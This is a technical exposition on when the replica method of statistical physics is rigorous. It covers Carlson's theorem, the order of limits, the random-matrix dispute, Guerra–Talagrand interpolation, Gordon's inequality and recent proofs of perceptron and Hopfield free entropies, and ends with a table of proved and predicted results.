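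Carlson's theorem gives a condition under which the continuation from whole numbers is unique. Suppose two functions are analytic for all complex $n$ with a non-negative real part and agree at every whole number. They must be identical if their difference grows no faster than $e^{c|n|}$ for some $c<\pi$. The limit is $\pi$ because $\sin(\pi n)$ vanishes at every whole number and grows like $e^{\pi|n|}$ in the imaginary direction.

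Many learning problems satisfy this condition. If the loss is never negative and the prior over the weights is normalised, $Z$ lies between 0 and 1. Then $|Z^n|\le1$ for every $n$ with a non-negative real part, and the average of $Z^n$ obeys the same bound. If $Z$ has a different upper bound, one can divide by it first, as *Role of the Finite Replica Analysis in the Mean-Field Theory* does for a spin model. *Exact Analytic Continuation with Respect to the Replica Number* applies the theorem to a random energy model with discrete energies.

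The theorem does not cover the SK model with Gaussian couplings, where $\mathbb{E}Z^n$ grows like $e^{N\beta^2n^2/4}$. According to *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models* (2008), it does not cover the random energy model with Gaussian energies either.

Another check is to use models simple enough to calculate $\mathbb{E}Z^n$ for real $n$ as well as integer $n$. Shinzato (2017), in *Validation of the Replica Trick for Simple Models*, did this for an oscillator with a random frequency and got the same formula with and without replicas. The formula gives the correct average of $\log Z$, even though $\mathbb{E}Z^n$ is infinite for all $n\ge2$ in one case. However, Dotsenko (2010), in *One more discussion of the replica trick*, worked through the calculation for two one-dimensional models and found that the standard procedure is formally impossible at one stage.

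### Taking $N$ to infinity first

Taking $N$ to infinity before $n$ goes to zero can give the wrong answer. Let $Z=e^{2N}$ with probability $1/N$ and $Z=e^N$ otherwise. Then $\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z$ tends to 1. But for any fixed $n>0$, the rare outcome dominates $\mathbb{E}Z^n$ as $N$ grows, so $\frac{1}{nN}\log\mathbb{E}Z^n$ tends to 2.

The order makes no difference if unusual samples are exponentially rare. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, so that no single example can change $\log Z$ by more than $\beta$, a standard inequality together with Jensen's gives

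$$0\;\le\;\frac{1}{nN}\log\mathbb{E}Z^n-\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z\;\le\;\frac{n\,\alpha\beta^2}{8}.$$

The upper bound does not depend on $N$ and vanishes as $n$ goes to zero, so taking the limits in either order gives the same result at any positive temperature. Van Hemmen and Palmer proved that exchanging the limits is valid for the SK model in *The replica method and solvable spin glass model* (1979). They extended the proof to spins with short-range interactions in *The thermodynamic limit and the replica method for short-range random systems* (1982).

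Van Hemmen and Palmer ruled out the exchange of limits as the cause of the SK model's unphysical solution and blamed the continuation in $n$. The continuation can fail even when Carlson's theorem applies. In the earlier example with two outcomes, $Z$ is $e^{3N}$ with probability $e^{-N}$ and $e^N$ otherwise. Because $Z$ is bounded, the values of $\mathbb{E}Z^n$ at whole $n$ determine it for every $n$ at finite $N$. But the replica calculation only provides the growth rate, the limit of $\frac1N\log\mathbb{E}Z^n$, and only at whole $n$. Those values all lie on the branch $3n-1$, but a different branch is correct below $n=\frac12$, and continuing $3n-1$ to $n=0$ gives a divergent result.

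The random energy model behaves in a similar way. At half its transition temperature, the growth rate is

$$\begin{cases}(1+4n^2)\ln2 & n\ge\tfrac12,\\ 4n\ln2 & n\le\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Rare samples with exceptionally low energy dominate the average above $n=\frac12$, while typical samples dominate below it. The two branches match in value and slope where they meet, so the change can't be detected from the values at $n=1,2,3,\dots$. The lower branch leads to the correct free entropy, $4\ln2$. The change occurs exactly at the block size that one-step RSB finds for this temperature, $m=\frac12$. The function is smooth at finite $N$, and the break appears only as $N\to\infty$. Choosing the right form for the overlaps amounts to guessing which branch extends to $n=0$.

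### A negative number of pairs

A simple case shows how a negative number of pairs turns maxima into minima. Suppose that the exponent is largest when every overlap equals $q^*$, and that it falls by $A(q_{ab}-q^*)^2$ when the overlap of one pair moves away. If all the overlaps move together to $q$, the total change is

$$-A\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,(q-q^*)^2.$$

There are three pairs for $n=3$, one for $n=2$ and none for $n=1$. For $n=\frac12$ the formula gives $-\frac18$ pairs, so the change is positive and $q^*$ is a minimum. Dividing by $n$ and letting $n$ go to zero leaves $+\frac A2(q-q^*)^2$. The stationary point is still $q^*$, and the effect of each pair keeps its sign.

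This explains why the sign changes, but it does not prove that the minimum is the right answer. Laplace's method does not apply at $n=\frac12$, because there is no integral over half a replica. The better justification came from proofs that do not use replicas.

### The dispute over random matrices

The best-known critique of the method concerns the eigenvalues of large random Hermitian matrices with Gaussian entries. Replicas apply because the eigenvalue statistics can be derived from the logarithm of a determinant, and the exact answers are known, so the method's results can be checked. Verbaarschot and Zirnbauer (1985), in *Critique of the replica trick*, used the method to calculate the correlation between the positions of two eigenvalues. The calculation can approach $n=0$ from either positive or negative powers of the determinant. According to Zirnbauer's later summary, the two versions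 gave different answers and both were wrong, except for eigenvalues far apart.

In 1999 Kamenev and Mézard, in *Wigner-Dyson Statistics from the Replica Method*, replied that the earlier calculation had left out saddle points that break replica symmetry. If $s$ is the distance between two eigenvalues in units of the average spacing, the exact density of pairs, relative to independent eigenvalues, is

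$$1-\frac{\sin^2(\pi s)}{(\pi s)^2}=1-\frac{1}{2\pi^2s^2}+\frac{\cos(2\pi s)}{2\pi^2s^2}.$$

The symmetric saddle point gives the smooth part, and one of the additional saddle points gives the oscillation. To derive this, Kamenev and Mézard extended a finite sum over saddle points to an infinite one, which diverges when $n$ is not a whole number. They acknowledged that this step was heuristic.

Zirnbauer objected that, with positive powers, the calculation gives an eigenvalue density of exactly zero at every whole $n$, because the saddle points come in pairs whose contributions cancel. One gets a sensible density at $n=0$ only if one discards half of them. He attributed the exact agreement for two eigenvalues to a special property of these matrices that makes the saddle-point approximation exact. *Random matrices and the replica method* (1999) answered that both versions can reproduce the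 full formulas, and for a wider class of matrices.

Kanzieper (2009), in *Replica Approach in Random Matrix Theory*, traces the early failures to assuming that the continuation is unique and to continuing results that are only approximate at whole $n$. The remedy he describes is to calculate $\mathbb{E}Z^n$ exactly. The exact results for neighbouring values of $n$ obey the Toda lattice equation, which leads to a differential equation where $n$ is an ordinary coefficient that can be taken to zero.

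The dispute is about details on the scale of the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. The overall density of eigenvalues was never disputed, because the simplest saddle point gives it correctly. Most learning results need only leading-order quantities of this kind, such as the eigenvalue average in ridge regression.

### Interpolating to a solvable model

Francesco Guerra found a way to check the SK model's formulas without replicas. The idea is to change the model gradually into one with independent spins and to keep track of the free entropy along the way. For $t$ between 0 and 1, let

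$$Z_t=\sum_\sigma\exp\Big\{\beta\sqrt t\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j+\beta\sqrt{(1-t)\,q}\,\sum_i z_i\sigma_i\Big\},$$

where the $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian variables and $q$ is any number between 0 and 1. At $t=1$ this is the SK model. At $t=0$ each spin feels only its own random field, and the free entropy is $\mathbb{E}_z\log[2\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)]$.

To differentiate with respect to $t$, one uses the identity $\mathbb{E}[g f(g)]=\mathbb{E}f'(g)$ for a standard Gaussian variable $g$. It turns every random coefficient into a thermal average, and only the overlap $q_{12}$ between two copies of the system remains:

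$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z_t=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big[(1-q)^2-\mathbb{E}\big\langle(q_{12}-q)^2\big\rangle_t\Big].$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z=\mathbb{E}_z\log\big[2\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)\big]+\frac{\beta^2(1-q)^2}{4}-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\big\langle(q_{12}-q)^2\big\rangle_t\,dt.$$

The first two terms are Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's formula, and the last term is never positive, so their formula is an upper bound for every $q$ and every $N$. Minimizing over $q$ gives the best bound, which is why the minimum is the sensible choice. The formula is exact only if the overlap of two real copies stays close to $q$ along the whole path.

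Guerra then replaced each field $z_i$ with a sum of fields arranged in a hierarchy, and found that Parisi's formula is an upper bound for every choice of the function $x$. In 2006 Michel Talagrand proved the matching lower bound, which completed the proof of Parisi's formula, as *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2026) recounts. He studied two copies of the system with their overlap held fixed, and compared systems with $N$ and $N-1$ spins.

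Talagrand's proof also covers many models in which groups of more than two spins interact, but groups of three, for example, are harder. The square in the last term then becomes

$$(q_{12}-q)^2\,(q_{12}+2q),$$

which is negative if $q_{12}<-2q$, so the bound no longer follows directly. Dmitry Panchenko later extended the formula to these models. *Parisi formula and large deviations for mean-field spin glasses with Mattis interactions* (2026) adds a term to the energy that depends on the overlap with a fixed pattern, and proves a formula of the same type under a convexity condition.

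### When the student knows the model

For a Bayes-optimal student, interpolation can give the whole answer. Suppose that the student has a noisy measurement of the product of every pair of signal components,

$$y_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac sN}\;w_i^*w_j^*+\text{noise},$$

with noise of variance 1. The interpolation reduces the signal strength of these measurements from $s$ to $ts$. To make up for the loss, it gives the student a separate noisy copy of each component, with signal-to-noise ratio $s\int_t^1q(t')\,dt'$ for some function $q(t)$. If $R$ is the overlap between signal and student, the same steps lead to

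$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z\approx\psi\Big(s\int_0^1q\,dt\Big)-\frac s4\int_0^1q^2\,dt+\frac s4\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\big\langle(R-q)^2\big\rangle_t\,dt.$$

Here $\psi$ is the one-component function from the formula for the smallest error, and $Z$ leaves out factors that do not depend on the student's weights. The last term is now positive because, by the Nishimori identity, the terms with two students and those with a student and the signal combine to reverse its sign. The free entropy is therefore at least $\psi(sq)-sq^2/4$ for any constant $q$, and maximizing over $q$ gives the best such bound.

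For the upper bound, one solves a differential equation to make $q(t)$ equal the average overlap at each $t$. In the Bayes-optimal case, a small change to the model makes the overlap self-averaging, so the last term vanishes. The average of $q^2$ is at least the square of the average of $q$, so the remaining expression cannot exceed the same maximum, and the upper bound equals the lower bound.

Jean Barbier and Nicolas Macris developed this method, called adaptive interpolation. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues used a version with two functions for generalised linear models.

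Galen Reeves and Henry Pfister proved the replica formula for compressed sensing with Gaussian noise by adding one measurement at a time. If the current mean squared error is $M$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, a new measurement adds about $\frac12\log(1+M/\sigma^2)$ of information. They also showed that $M$ must solve the equation predicted by the replica method. When that equation has several solutions, the relation between information and error determines which one is correct. Their proof requires a technical condition on the signal's distribution.

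### Convex problems

If the loss is convex, one can often use an inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s to replace the whole data matrix with two random vectors. The calculation of Gardner's capacity is a short example.

Let the rows of $X$ be the $P$ patterns, multiplied by their labels, and let $w$ have length 1. The perceptron can store the patterns with margin $\kappa$ if some $w$ makes every component of $Xw$ at least $\kappa$. This is possible only if

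$$\min_{|w|=1}\;\max_{|u|=1,\,u\ge0}\;\sum_\mu u_\mu\big(\kappa-(Xw)_\mu\big)$$

is zero or negative, since $u$ picks out the violated constraints. Gordon's inequality allows us to replace $u\cdot Xw$ by $g\cdot u+h\cdot w$, where $g$ and $h$ are vectors of independent standard Gaussian variables. The minimum over $w$ then contributes $-|h|$, or about $-\sqrt N$. The maximum over $u$ is the length of the vector with components $\max(\kappa-g_\mu,0)$. The result is approximately

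$$\sqrt N\left\{\sqrt{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(t+\kappa)^2;\;t>-\kappa\big]}-1\right\}.$$

Gordon's inequality bounds the perceptron's min-max problem by a simpler one, whose typical value changes sign at Gardner's capacity. This proves that, for any margin, a typical set of patterns has no solution above this load. If the margin is zero or positive, the problem is convex, and a solution typically exists below this load. At negative margins, the inequality proves only the upper bound. Mihailo Stojnic used this method for the perceptron, and Christos Thrampoulidis, Samet Oymak and Babak Hassibi extended it to the errors of students trained with a convex loss.

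Gardner's free entropy gives the volume of solutions at every load, as well as the capacity. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved the formula in 2003 for margins of zero or more. Their proof uses the convexity of the solution set to show that the overlap between two solutions hardly fluctuates.

### Perceptrons at every load

Binary weights, negative margins and loads beyond capacity are much harder. In the interpolation for a perceptron, the last term is a product of two deviations rather than a square. One deviation is for the overlap of the weights, and the other is for an overlap that measures how strongly the patterns push on the weights. This product can have either sign, so it provides no bound.

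For a long time, proofs for binary weights covered only special cases. Talagrand proved the replica-symmetric formula at small loads, and Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues extended the result to a broader class of losses in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*. The proof of the capacity of 0.833 established when solutions exist but did not give the free entropy in general.

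In autumn 2026, several proofs appeared within weeks of one another, which Chen and Mourrat survey. For weights on a sphere, the formula is

$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z\to\min_x\left\{\frac12\int_0^1\left[\frac{1}{\int_t^1x(s)\,ds}-\frac{1}{1-t}\right]dt+\alpha\,u(0,0)\right\}.$$

Here $x(t)$ has the same meaning as in Parisi's formula, and $u(t,s)$ solves the same equation with $\frac12$ in place of $\frac{\beta^2}{2}$. The solution now starts from $u(1,s)=-\beta\ell(s)$, where $\ell(s)$ is the loss on a pattern with stability $s$.

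If $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a single overlap $q$, the first integral becomes $\frac12[\log(1-q)+q/(1-q)]$, which is Gardner's entropic term, and $u(0,0)$ becomes her average of $\log H$. Binary weights change only the entropic term.

OpenAI released proofs dated 24 September for binary weights with any bounded loss, and for spherical weights with a bounded continuous loss. Aronow and Lopatto proved the spherical formula for smooth losses that are bounded below but not necessarily above. Fu and Sohn covered both kinds of weights for losses with a bounded slope, including losses that vary randomly from pattern to pattern. All these losses are finite, whereas Gardner's volume corresponds to an infinite penalty for each violated constraint, so deriving capacities from these results requires a further argument.

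Chen and Mourrat's own approach explains why the formula has this form. They add two random fields to the model, one of strength $q_1$ on the weights and one of strength $q_2$ on the stabilities. A time $t$ measures how much of each stability still comes from the real pattern. Let $F$ be minus the free entropy of this enlarged model. At $t=0$ the weights and the patterns decouple, and $F=\psi_1(q_1)+\psi_2(q_2)$ is easy to compute. If the overlaps hardly fluctuate, the average of their product is the product of their averages, and $F$ solves

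$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_2}.$$

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type familiar from classical mechanics. (In the full theory, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are functions, which allows for RSB.) The textbook solutions do not apply, because the right-hand side is neither convex nor concave and $\psi_2$, which contains the loss, need not be convex. But $\psi_1$ is convex. If it were a straight line $pq_1-c$, the solution would be

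$$F=p\,q_1-c+\psi_2(q_2+tp),$$

as one can check by differentiating. A convex function is the maximum of the straight lines below it, and Chen and Mourrat proved that the solution is likewise the maximum of these simple solutions. They report that ChatGPT 5.6 helped them to recognise that two earlier formulas agreed, which led them to this theorem, and assisted with the proofs.

They prove that the free entropy follows this solution for one class of perceptrons with binary weights. In this class, the factor that each pattern contributes to $Z$ is an average of exponentials in the stability, so the perceptron is equivalent to a magnet with two layers of spins. Counting errors falls outside this class because its factor jumps at the margin.

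For general losses, Chen and Mourrat show that the proposed formula solves the equation, but not that the free entropy converges to this formula. The other 2026 theorems confirm the formula where they apply. Chen and Mourrat also propose formulas for patterns that form two Gaussian clusters with opposite labels. For spherical weights, they rigorously reduce this problem to one with random losses, which Fu and Sohn's theorem covers. The formula for binary weights remains a prediction.

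*Free energy of the Hopfield model* (2026), by Ali, Boursier and colleagues, uses a related method to derive the free entropy of Hopfield's network at every temperature and load. The limit depends on whether the patterns are Gaussian or $\pm1$. The paper shows that $\pm1$ patterns are equivalent to Gaussian ones plus a finite number of random fields with $\pm1$ values. The result does not prove the capacity of 0.138, because close to that load the recall states do not have the lowest energy and so do not determine the free entropy at low temperature.

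### Which predictions are theorems

| Model class | Proved | Proved under extra conditions | Only predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin glasses with every spin coupled to every other | Parisi formula for the SK model and for larger interacting groups | Models with an added fixed pattern, given convexity | |
| Hopfield network | Free entropy at every temperature and load | Stable states near the patterns, up to a load of 0.113 | Capacity of 0.138 |
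| Spherical perceptron | Gardner's formula for margins of zero or more | Formula with RSB, for the classes of finite loss above | |
| Binary perceptron | Capacity of 0.833 at zero margin | Free entropy, for bounded losses or losses with bounded slope | Patterns in two clusters |
| Bayes-optimal generalised linear models | Smallest error for Gaussian inputs | Phase retrieval with products of a Gaussian and another matrix, for a Gaussian signal | Other rotationally invariant matrices |
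| Training with a convex loss | Training and test error for Gaussian inputs, under mild conditions | Non-Gaussian inputs for which universality holds | |
| Training with a non-convex loss, multi-index labels | | Lowest loss for one projection at large enough loads | Lowest loss for several projections |
| Networks with hidden layers or attention heads | | | Learning curves of committee machines trained on a loss, of very wide networks and of attention heads |
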